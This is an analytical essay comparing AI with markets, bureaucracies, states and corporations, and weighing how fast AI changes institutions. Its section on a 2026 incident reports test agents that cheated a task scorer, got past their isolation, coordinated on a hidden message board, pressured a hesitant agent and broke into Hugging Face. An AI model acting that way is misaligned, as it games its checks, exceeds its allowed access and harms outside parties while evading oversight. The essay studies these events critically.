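Danzig counts markets, bureaucracies and machines as three artificial intelligences because they all take in a narrow range of standard inputs and find patterns in them without grasping the causes. In the same way, someone can forecast rain from a falling barometer and know nothing about air pressure. Danzig also gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who spent four years trying to fit a shape to the planets' orbits and found that an ellipse worked, without understanding why. Isaac Newton later explained it. Danzig thinks markets, junior officials and machines can find patterns as Kepler did but can't explain them as Newton did. He exempts senior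 officials because they can ask what a rule is for.

The three systems get their data in different ways. Governments order people to supply it, markets reward people for revealing what they know, and machines mostly collect what others have left behind. Some modern translation programs, for example, learned from correlations between the French, English and German versions of published European Union documents.

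Bureaucracies and markets also treat data differently. An official who decides a disability claim must rely on the file, and it would be misconduct to let the weather affect the decision, whereas the price of wheat is supposed to change with the weather. Danzig thinks societies do better with both, and compares them to knives and spoons, which suit different uses.

He concludes that the most urgent question about AI is how companies and governments will use it. This is sensible, but it would apply to any powerful tool, so it doesn't depend on the resemblance. He also argues that even a superintelligent machine would be helpless without data about the people it was trying to influence. That is true, but people have already put so much about themselves online that it offers little protection.

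### A library that rewrites its books

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, make a narrower comparison, limited to large models such as those behind chatbots, which learn statistical patterns from enormous collections of text and images. A library gives people access to what others have written. A market or a government office also reorganises what people know into something new, such as a price or an official statistic. Large models do both. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

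They think this comparison makes AI more important, because printing, markets and bureaucracies changed whole societies. The comparison also suggests what to do. Printing eventually led to libel laws and peer review, and banking to deposit insurance, but only because people worked to create them.

The comparison also points to a weakness in statistical models, which do best on cases that were common in their training data and worst on rare or new ones. The officials who handled Bernt Balchen's citizenship application could at least see that a base in Antarctica was unusual, but Farrell and Shalizi point out that a model may give no sign that a case is unlike anything in its training data.

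The more disputed part of the thesis is that large models are not agents. People perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models do none of this, and that making them larger will not help. They accept that some future artificial system could, since human brains do. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) had written that machine learning would not rise up against people any more, or any less, than markets and bureaucracies already had. That would not have reassured Polanyi, who argued that unregulated markets do serious harm to society.

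### Hobbes's artificial man

The political theorist David Runciman makes almost the opposite comparison in *The Handover* (2023). He thinks states and companies resemble AI because they are agents. He starts with Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an "artificial man" in *Leviathan* (1651), soon after the English Civil War. In Hobbes's picture, officials are its joints, rewards and punishments its nerves, and sovereignty its soul. People who would otherwise fight agree to let one person or assembly decide for them, and each decision then counts as everyone's, even if some opposed it.

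A state can do things that none of its members could do alone. In 2015 the British government paid off bonds that had refinanced debts from the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Nobody alive had borrowed the money, but the state still owed it. Companies can also own property, make promises and outlive their founders. Runciman calls the spread of such artificial persons the first Singularity, after the term for a future moment when AI transforms human life beyond recognition. On this view, people gave artificial decision-makers power over themselves long ago, and much now depends on how states and companies combine with AI.

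This version applies to states and companies but not to markets. A farmer could sue an elevator company in Chicago, but he could not sue the wheat market. Runciman's reasoning also conflicts with that of Farrell and his colleagues, who think it is a mistake to treat markets, states or large models as agents at all.

The state, which Hobbes called an "artificial man", is made up of real people. When it goes to war, someone signs the order and others carry it out, and any of them may hesitate. A machine that acts by itself has no people carrying out its decisions who might hesitate.

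### Companies as slow AI

In a talk in Leipzig in December 2017, published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the science fiction writer Charles Stross used the history of companies as a guide to what AI might do. Tim B., in *Notes from Charles Stross, “Dude, you broke the future,” talk*, quotes him as saying that people developed AI between 1553 and 1844, in the form of "very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". In 1553 London merchants pooled their money to look for a north-east passage to Asia, and in 1844 Parliament let people create a company simply by registering it. According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross argued that companies show what happens when people build something to pursue growth above every moral consideration.

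Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, made a similar comparison that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). Elon Musk had imagined an AI that was told to pick strawberries and ended up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this described a technology company well. He suggested that the people who ran such companies feared AI because they imagined it behaving as they did.

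In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander (2018) agreed that companies and a badly designed AI might both pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value, but he objected to using this likeness to dismiss the danger from AI. Fusion power stations would work much as stars do, he argued, but that is no reason to think engineers will never build one. Alexander also traced the fear to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than to Silicon Valley, though Norbert Wiener had made much the same argument in 1960, using a bottle factory as his example.

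Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was mainly attacking capitalism, and that his criticism would hold even if AI were dangerous. That is a fair defence of much of the essay, but Chiang also doubts the danger itself. He told Perrigo, a reporter for *Time*, that a computer making itself superintelligent was an interesting idea for a story, but that it was jarring to hear people discuss it as a real prospect. He needs a separate argument for this doubt, because the faults of companies are not evidence of what computers can or can't do.

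The two dangers can also combine. A company that pursues only growth may train an AI to pursue only growth, and then has less reason than anyone else to correct it.

### Go players and aircraft engineers

Yudkowsky replied to such comparisons in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, arguing that companies greatly outperform individuals only at work that many people can divide up. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the engines. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go, the Asian board game, in 2010, it would still have lost to the world champion, because thousands of colleagues would not have made its best player much better.

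He also mentioned a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. They gave him a hard game, but he won. In 2016 Google's DeepMind beat one of the world's best Go players by building a program, AlphaGo, not by pooling the skill of its staff.

Adding people to a company also doesn't make any of them think faster. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours are steps that must be done one after another. If *n* people share the rest perfectly, the project takes 100 + 900/*n* hours. Nine people finish in 200 hours and 900 people in 101, but no number of people can finish in less than 100. Real teams are slower than this, because talking to each other takes time. A machine that thinks ten times as fast as a person would need 100 hours by itself, and nine copies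 sharing the work perfectly would need 20.

AISafety.info adds Bostrom's distinction between thinking faster, thinking in greater numbers and thinking better. It suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, although Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, and Einstein had help with the mathematics from Marcel Grossmann, but it is hard to see how a committee could have reached the theory by voting.

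Yudkowsky also argues that a company can't redesign the minds it depends on. It can train people and give them better tools, but its attempts to improve how it thinks often just produce more internal rules. He notes that very few companies have employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be finished on time, perhaps because the results of these internal prediction markets embarrass managers. But this example shows a lack of interest in improving, not an inability to improve.

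Finally, a company consists of people, who may refuse orders. Yudkowsky contrasts it with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because it has no other goal. Even a tobacco company's employees would object to doing that. Executives also worry about going to prison, and they face governments, competitors and customers who think as fast as they do.

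This is convincing about extreme acts but much less so about ordinary harm. Tobacco companies sold cigarettes for decades after their own scientists knew the risks. At the Post Office, employees who knew or should have known that Horizon made errors let the prosecutions go on. Each person in a large organisation does only a small part of the work, so many are never asked to do anything that seems worth refusing. The safeguard also weakens if a company replaces its employees with software.

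Yudkowsky compared companies with a machine that nobody has built, one that could improve its own design and run perfectly cooperative copies of itself. His argument shows that companies are a poor guide to such a machine, but it is much less relevant to whether they are a good guide to a chatbot.

### Do machines still only correlate?

In 2022 Danzig wrote that insight into causes "remains an exclusively human power". He relied on experts who thought AI systems almost entirely lacked the ability to form concepts as people do. Their view was reasonable at the time but now looks outdated.

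*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models reached its answers. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found internal activity that stood for Texas and led from the question to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it was using something like the concept of a state. A model could also answer correctly just by learning that "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together, and the researchers found a direct association of that kind too. However, they work for the company that made the model, and they reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried.

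Keyon Vafa and colleagues came close to testing Danzig's astronomy example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their paths very accurately, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. If the model had learned Newton's law, the predicted forces should have followed it. Instead, the formula that best fit the predictions made no physical sense, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. As Danzig would have expected, the model could predict orbits, as Kepler did, without having learned Newton's law. But the model was small and trained only on orbital data, so the result is weak evidence about larger models that have also been trained on physics textbooks.

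Mathematics is clearer evidence against him. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by writing out full proofs. In January 2026 AI systems, with little human help, proved an answer to a question about factorials posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People then found that mathematicians had already proved similar results by similar methods, so the systems may have been adapting existing ideas. Most human mathematicians do that too, and a valid proof gives reasons for its conclusion, which a correlation does not.

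Danzig's other premise, that machines accept only narrow inputs, has also weakened. A benefits form may have a box for income but nowhere to say that an employer pays late, whereas a language model can read a letter explaining this. Prices and tick-boxes have not changed in the same way, so machines now resemble markets and bureaucracies less than they did when he wrote. His advice to watch how institutions use machines is still good.

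### Systems sold as agents

The claim that large models are not agents has become harder to defend since companies began selling AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools with little human direction. For example, a programmer can ask a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the program, changes a few lines and runs the tests. If a test fails, it uses the error message to try a different fix.

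A language model estimates which text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Shalizi answers that telling it to "be an agent" just makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks worrying about such models running out of control makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue, because in his view they have no beliefs, desires or plans, and not even a goal in the way that a thermostat has one.

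The thermostat is a poor choice for Shalizi's argument. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. A coding agent has a goal in the same sense, since it runs the tests, finds out which ones fail and changes the program until they pass. The language model alone may not meet Shalizi's standard, but the model, the tools and the tests together do. People who buy an agent, or are harmed by one, are dealing with the whole system.

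Training has also moved away from imitating text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its model R1-Zero, which it had trained by rewarding correct answers and a required format, without giving it examples of human reasoning to copy. The model's success rate on problems from an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Shalizi notes that developers can train a model to do something other than match its source texts, and he thinks the possibilities are huge, but he does not consider how such training affects his comparison with a card catalogue.

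Agents can also be very bad at their jobs, but they still make decisions, which a card catalogue cannot do. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave staff a discount although nearly all its customers were staff, and lost money overall.

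Farrell and Shalizi also argue that language models do not optimise anything, although developers use optimisation to train them. They cite *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), in which Alexander Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned. This finding is a good reason to doubt that today's agents relentlessly pursue a single goal, as the paperclip maximiser would, but they could be inconsistent and still be agents, as people are.

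Farrell and colleagues also conceded that future systems might be more like agents. They were writing about large models "at present and in the immediate future", and developers have since done more than make the models larger. But their article treats agents and social technologies as alternatives, and a company is both, because it organises what thousands of people know and also signs contracts and buys its competitors. They are right that large models depend on what people have written, and that this raises questions about who should profit. Those questions remain even if the systems built on the models can act.

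### Replacing officials with AI

The practical question in this dispute is whether AI could take over the work of government offices. In *AGI, governments, and free societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier consider what would happen if it did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision. They start from Simon's idea that people build organisations because their attention and knowledge are limited. An AGI would not have these limits. They imagine either a "single, vast, AGI system" that handles every task through one interface, or many separate AI officials who apply stated criteria without emotion, as Weber's ideal official would. Decisions would be faster and more predictable. They accept that government might also become harder to understand, drift away from what the public wants and leave people less free.

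Farrell and Shalizi reply that this misunderstands what officials do. Much of their work is choosing between public goals that share no common measure, as with Milwaukee's playgrounds. One of their examples, taken from Simon, is the agency that created jobs for unemployed Americans in the 1930s. It was supposed to help people immediately and also to revive the economy, and the two aims often required different projects.

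Suppose the agency can either build roads by hand, which employs 900 people for a year and adds $2 million to later production, or build a dam, which employs 300 people for a year and adds $8 million. If a year's work for an unemployed person is worth *v* dollars to the public, the roads are better when 900*v* + 2 million is more than 300*v* + 8 million, that is, when *v* is above $10,000. A computer can find this useful threshold instantly, but more computation can't determine *v*, because people disagree about how much relief from unemployment is worth.

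An AI could still suggest a figure, or recommend the dam. Farrell and Shalizi answer that nobody has a general way to measure whether it struck the right balance, so nobody can train it to do better. They are right, but nobody has such a measure for officials either. Their argument shows that AI would not solve the problem, but it doesn't show that people handle it better. The stronger reason to leave such choices with people is that voters can remove a minister who sets *v* too low.

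Officials also keep adjusting their goals as they work. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that most coordination in government happens this way, between offices that deal with each other directly, and that only a small part comes from orders from the top. When officials meet a case that the rules don't cover, they can use it to work out what the policy should mean. Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, two computer scientists whom Farrell and Shalizi cite, argue that an algorithm in the same position applies the categories it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. This was a strong objection to the algorithms of 2019, when they wrote. A language model can at least read an explanation of why a case is unusual, but it may still treat that case like the common ones it most resembles.

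Some people like the idea of AI officials because AI would obey orders. Dean Ball, who later helped to draft the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's orders lose accuracy at every level of management, and that millions of AI agents could carry them out without this loss. Such officials would have appealed to Frederick the Great, whose own officials ignored his decrees against serfdom, but also to rulers with worse ideas.

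Rulers who used language models would still have trouble finding out what was happening below them. In Mao's China, provincial officials exaggerated the harvest, the government took grain according to their figures, and more than 30 million people starved. More recently, Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and some officials have falsified the numbers. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to keep distorting information if leaders get their reports from a language model instead, because junior officials will write the documents it uses.

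They do think that AI can help offices in more modest ways. The branches of the American armed forces use such different terms that the Defense Department has a programme to standardise them, and language models are very good at translating one office's jargon into another's. The models could also connect records that nobody has read together, such as files in a Nebraska field office and statistics collected in Florida. But a smooth translation may hide a difference in how two offices work until they try to do something together.

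Around the start of Trump's second term, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, whether dismissing large numbers of expert staff would endanger national security. The person said it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of their jobs anyway. An agency that keeps its experts until it is clear that software can replace them may pay some salaries for longer than necessary. But if it dismisses them first and the software falls short, it has lost the people who could have done the work and would have known what was going wrong.

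## Which features of present AI have no earlier parallel?

A government that replaces its officials with software loses their expertise and no longer needs them. Some researchers think institutions have served people largely because they needed people, and that AI could end that need. AI may also lack a real precedent in that it handles many kinds of work, sometimes acts in ways nobody asked for, and changes faster than governments usually make rules.

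### When institutions need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without any AI seizing power. It observes that governments and markets broadly give people what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But governments and companies also need people to work, pay taxes and obey the law willingly. The paper suggests that this need may matter more than votes, and that people overlook it because nobody has lived without it.

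If AI takes over the work, people lose influence as both workers and consumers. A strike has no force against a company that can run without the strikers, and shoppers without wages have little to spend. AI may also be better than people at harmful practices that are already profitable, such as making products addictive. Losses in one area then spread to others, because a company that makes large profits with few workers can spend them on lobbying. In the end people might be unable to steer any of these institutions, or even to afford land and energy in a fast-growing economy. Rising wages would not show that the danger had passed, because in the paper's simplified model wages grow while automation spreads and collapse shortly before it is complete.

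The paper's nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. If a government collects 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages, and neglects its schools until wages fall by a quarter, it loses 20 units. If 80 units came from AI companies and only 20 from taxes on wages, the same neglect would cost it 5. Its ministers might still care about schools, but they would have lost most of their financial reason to maintain them.

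Kuwait gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from oil and has no personal income tax. In May 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. But Kuwait had elected parliaments for much of the previous six decades while relying on oil revenue. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

Political scientists disagree about whether relying on oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that it did. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over profits that had gone to foreign oil companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from AI and whether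 a country has strong democratic institutions before that income arrives.

People can be needed and still have no say, as Max Weber observed of slaves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states which depended on people still murdered and enslaved them, but argue that there was a limit, because a state that failed to keep enough people alive and working eventually collapsed. Their argument is therefore more convincing about the very worst outcomes than about the loss of ordinary freedoms.

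One obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and share out the money. The paper objects that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them. But retired people are already in roughly this position. They live partly on state pensions and do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Votes count only because soldiers, police and officials act on election results, and because many of them would refuse to help a leader who ignored those results. The paper's argument therefore depends less on whether AI takes most jobs than on whether it replaces soldiers, police and officials.

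National statistics so far show little sign of the process. Workers' share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, by the paper's own account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) summarises the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth is average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Figures for a whole occupation can hide losses among young people trying to enter it, but they are hard to reconcile with a loss of economic influence that is already well under way.

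In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for whether they could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the answers word for word, which a few later regretted.

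Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these conversations higher than average. That trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. The study is good evidence that people sometimes hand over personal decisions and like doing so, but weak evidence about whether governments will stop needing people, because someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters still works, votes and pays taxes.

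### One technology for many kinds of work

Earlier machines generally took over one task and left related ones to people. Hollerith's tabulator could count census cards but could not punch them, so the census office still employed hundreds of clerks. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may take over the remaining tasks too. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves someone to decide which sum to do, whereas a language model can increasingly do both.

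In 2025 AI systems diagnosed difficult medical cases and wrote olympiad proofs, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found security flaws that the software's makers did not know about. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies have listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, several hundred of them "high-impact", though this count does not measure how well the systems work.

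Bureaucracy is a partial precedent for AI's range of uses, since the same methods of files, rules and ranks served tax offices, forests and armies. But a forestry office had to hire foresters, who could not also audit accounts for a tax office. Electricity also spread into almost every kind of work, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to it in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The comparison is a good one for how widely a technology can spread, but people still had to decide what to make with an electric motor, and a language model can take over part of that decision.

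People still lead at some important tasks, including choosing and carrying out original research. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay with the claim in its title that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The essay relies on only two case studies, so its conclusion could soon be out of date. People also remain far better at skilled physical work in unfamiliar places, such as repairing the pipes in an old house.

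Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first may soon face a serious test. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that a group of exceptionally accurate forecasters still beat the best model it had tested, with an error score of 0.081 against 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

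Some writers argue that people improve as their tools do, so a fair comparison is between AI and trained people who also have software. That is reasonable as long as the people contribute something. If a team of forecasters with an AI model does no better than the model alone, it is a stretch to call the team's performance a human ability.

Errors in a system with many uses can also do harm in more places. The errors that worried Babbage in astronomical tables could mislead astronomers and navigators, but a single language model may serve courts, hospitals and employers at once. If it gives lower ratings to people who write in a second language, someone could face the same bias when applying for a job, benefits and a loan, with no other office to turn to that judges differently.

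### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another, but some got past these restrictions and carried out the attack.

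Three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The incident began when agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they had worked out the answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's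 version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but gave the group useful information. Several wrote that the attack probably fell outside what they were allowed to do, but joined in anyway. When one agent paused for this reason, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

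The attack began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI's monitoring did not detect unusual activity on its own systems until 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

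Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and one OpenAI team saw this late that month. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. Agents rebuilt the board within days.

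METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, which excluded May and most of June. It could also remove confidential details from their report, though METR says the report notes any important removals. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Even the 70,000 messages were too many to read, since at ten seconds each they would take one person 24 eight-hour days.

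### A faulty program or something new?

Knight Capital's program also did enormous damage that nobody intended, and the firm's staff overlooked early warnings. But the program repeated a single action that a programmer had written years before. A limit on the size of its trades would have stopped it, because it could not look for a way round the limit. OpenAI's agents looked for ways round their restrictions, found new ways after the company repaired its system, and cooperated although nobody had set them up to.

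The incident was also much slower than Knight's 45 minutes. More than a week passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's alert because nobody was watching the right records. That was plenty of time for a person to act. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

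Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) calls such attacks "leaks, not heists". Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, thinks that stories about scheming agents miss the point, because OpenAI had trained a model to be unusually persistent and then run it without the usual safeguards. OpenAI says that a different, unreleased model did most of the damage, but that model was highly persistent too. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the unreleased model had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. Arthur Samuel could therefore still say that the machine produced only what people had put into it.

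Samuel's reply explains the behaviour but doesn't make it easier to foresee. OpenAI's engineers rewarded agents for completing tasks, and did not choose or expect an attack on another company. The real purpose was to find out what the models could do, but the agents pursued what Norbert Wiener called a colourful imitation of it.

In this respect the agents resembled badly managed staff more than a broken program. In 2016 American regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over it in the previous five years. The targets were enough to cause the fraud, so no manager needed to order it.

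But the bank's employees could lose their careers and reputations or go to prison, and some of them reported what was going on. Yudkowsky argues that companies are safer than machines because their members may refuse, and his argument depends on people like these. Nobody has shown that agents have a comparable reason to refuse. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that they were doing something unauthorised, but very few of those stopped as a result.

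The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which agents from leading developers defied their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. It is hard to say how common such behaviour is without knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get. The idea that it might be the last is speculation, but calling it a major warning shot seems right, because the agents did limited harm to a company that could recover and left records that people could study.

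### A rule that arrives a year late

Institutions have often needed many years to control a new system. Illinois took over grain inspection 15 years after Chicago introduced its grades. American lenders were using credit scores in the late 1950s, but Congress gave rejected applicants a right to specific reasons only in 1976. Congress created its first modern regulatory agency in 1887, to oversee the railways, but did not pass the Administrative Procedure Act until 1946.

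Some of this slowness comes from earlier attempts at control. Caputo argues that American agencies grew more expert to handle new technology, and that courts and Congress then demanded more records and reasons so that outsiders could check the agencies. Each demand was sensible, but together they made government slow. Officials recently needed three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. They had to process 700,000 comments, and they wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule, although the law requires only a concise explanation.

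AI developers release new models every few months. METR measures the models' progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Estimates of its growth vary, but several from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. If a rule written for agents that can handle two-hour tasks takes effect a year later, it will apply to agents that can handle 16-hour tasks. If it takes three years, like the limit on fine particles, the horizon will have doubled nine times and reached 1,024 hours, about half a working year.

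These results depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, and at that rate the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in one year and 35-fold in three. The trend also cannot continue for as long as some institutions have taken, because over the 15 years that Illinois needed, a four-month doubling time would turn a one-hour horizon into one of about four billion years.

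METR warns against reading too much into the measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls values above 16 hours unreliable because METR's task set contains too little to test them. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent. The tasks come mostly from software and can usually be scored automatically, whereas much office work cannot. The measure also uses a 50 per cent success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker, and a model's horizon at 80 per cent success is much shorter.

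A task eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, either. Some rules hardly depend on what a system can do. The futures exchange's five-second pause in 2010 worked without anyone knowing which program was selling, and a duty to keep records applies equally to a two-hour task and a 16-hour one. Caputo suggests that when an agency uses AI in its decisions, a significant change to the model should trigger a new review. Reviews would then become more frequent as development sped up, although the reviewers might struggle to keep up.

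Institutions can also act quickly when they already have the authority and know what to do. American regulators approved trading pauses for individual shares about a month after the Flash Crash. Caputo adds that AI could help officials read those 700,000 comments and help courts check the officials' reasoning. That would shorten some delays, but it cannot settle disagreements, and lawsuits over a rule are usually about who has to pay.

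### AI that helps to build AI

The pace could increase if AI speeds up its own development, as I. J. Good predicted in 1965. Grain elevators and tabulating machines were of little use in designing their successors. Computers are a closer precedent, since engineers have used them to design new chips for decades, but the engineers still decided what to try.

AI now does some of the work of AI research. METR's investigators had agents do much of the analysis of the Hugging Face attack, although people set the questions and had to allow for the agents' mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and that more unsolved problems stood in the way than they had realised. In August 2026 the two still thought that agents could not do open-ended research.

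Even if AI writes most of the code, development may not become several times faster. Suppose an engineer spends 15 hours of her 40-hour week writing code. AI cuts those 15 hours to 3, but she spends 6 extra hours checking what it wrote. She now finishes the week's work in 34 hours, a saving of 15 per cent. To measure how much AI speeds up its research, a company therefore has to compare how long projects take with and without it.

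If agents remain poor at choosing what to investigate, people will still choose the experiments and AI will speed them up, so progress will be faster but not explosive. If agents become good at it, what happens next depends on whether each improvement is harder to find than the last, a question that Good passed over and that nobody yet has the evidence to settle.

### Does slow adoption give people time?

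Narayanan and Kapoor offer the main reply to worries about pace. In an April 2025 essay and later updates, they argue that new AI capabilities affect society only after several slower steps. Companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change their procedures and sometimes the law. Better models do not speed up the last steps much. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though the drawbacks are well known.

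They support this with figures on use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. In one survey, 11 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12 per cent in 2024. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, cites a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours on it. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and use has grown since, but they still show that counting users can mislead if it ignores how much they use the technology.

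Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to jobs in a June 2026 essay, which Willison quotes on his blog. They say there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some level of ability. They base this on software engineering, where few regulations stand in the way of automation. Software engineering is a well-chosen test, but the evidence covers only models up to 2026, and the conclusion might not hold for a model that could handle the remaining parts of an engineer's job.

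The reply is persuasive about most of the economy, and it weakens the case for gradual disempowerment in the next few years. A hospital or a tax office cannot reorganise itself every four months, however capable a new model is. But the reply does not cover dangers that do not depend on adoption, one of which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker who uses AI to break into a power company does not have to wait for anyone to change their procedures.

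The attack on Hugging Face exposes another gap. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, harming another company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that keeping it under control did not seem particularly hard. They could answer that running thousands of agents on real computers is a kind of deployment, and that ordinary security measures would have prevented the attack. Both points are fair, but the first implies that deployment begins inside the developer's own offices, before customers, regulators or slow-moving organisations can delay it.

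AI companies are also the organisations least affected by slow adoption. They know the technology, write most of their own rules, and have staff who can start using a new model on the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improving AI would still run into limits outside the laboratory, such as the need for real-world data and other people's permission, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls their framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and explains why self-improvement doesn't worry him much. The critics most worried about pace expect such a discontinuity, so here the two sides disagree more about what will happen than about how societies adopt technology.

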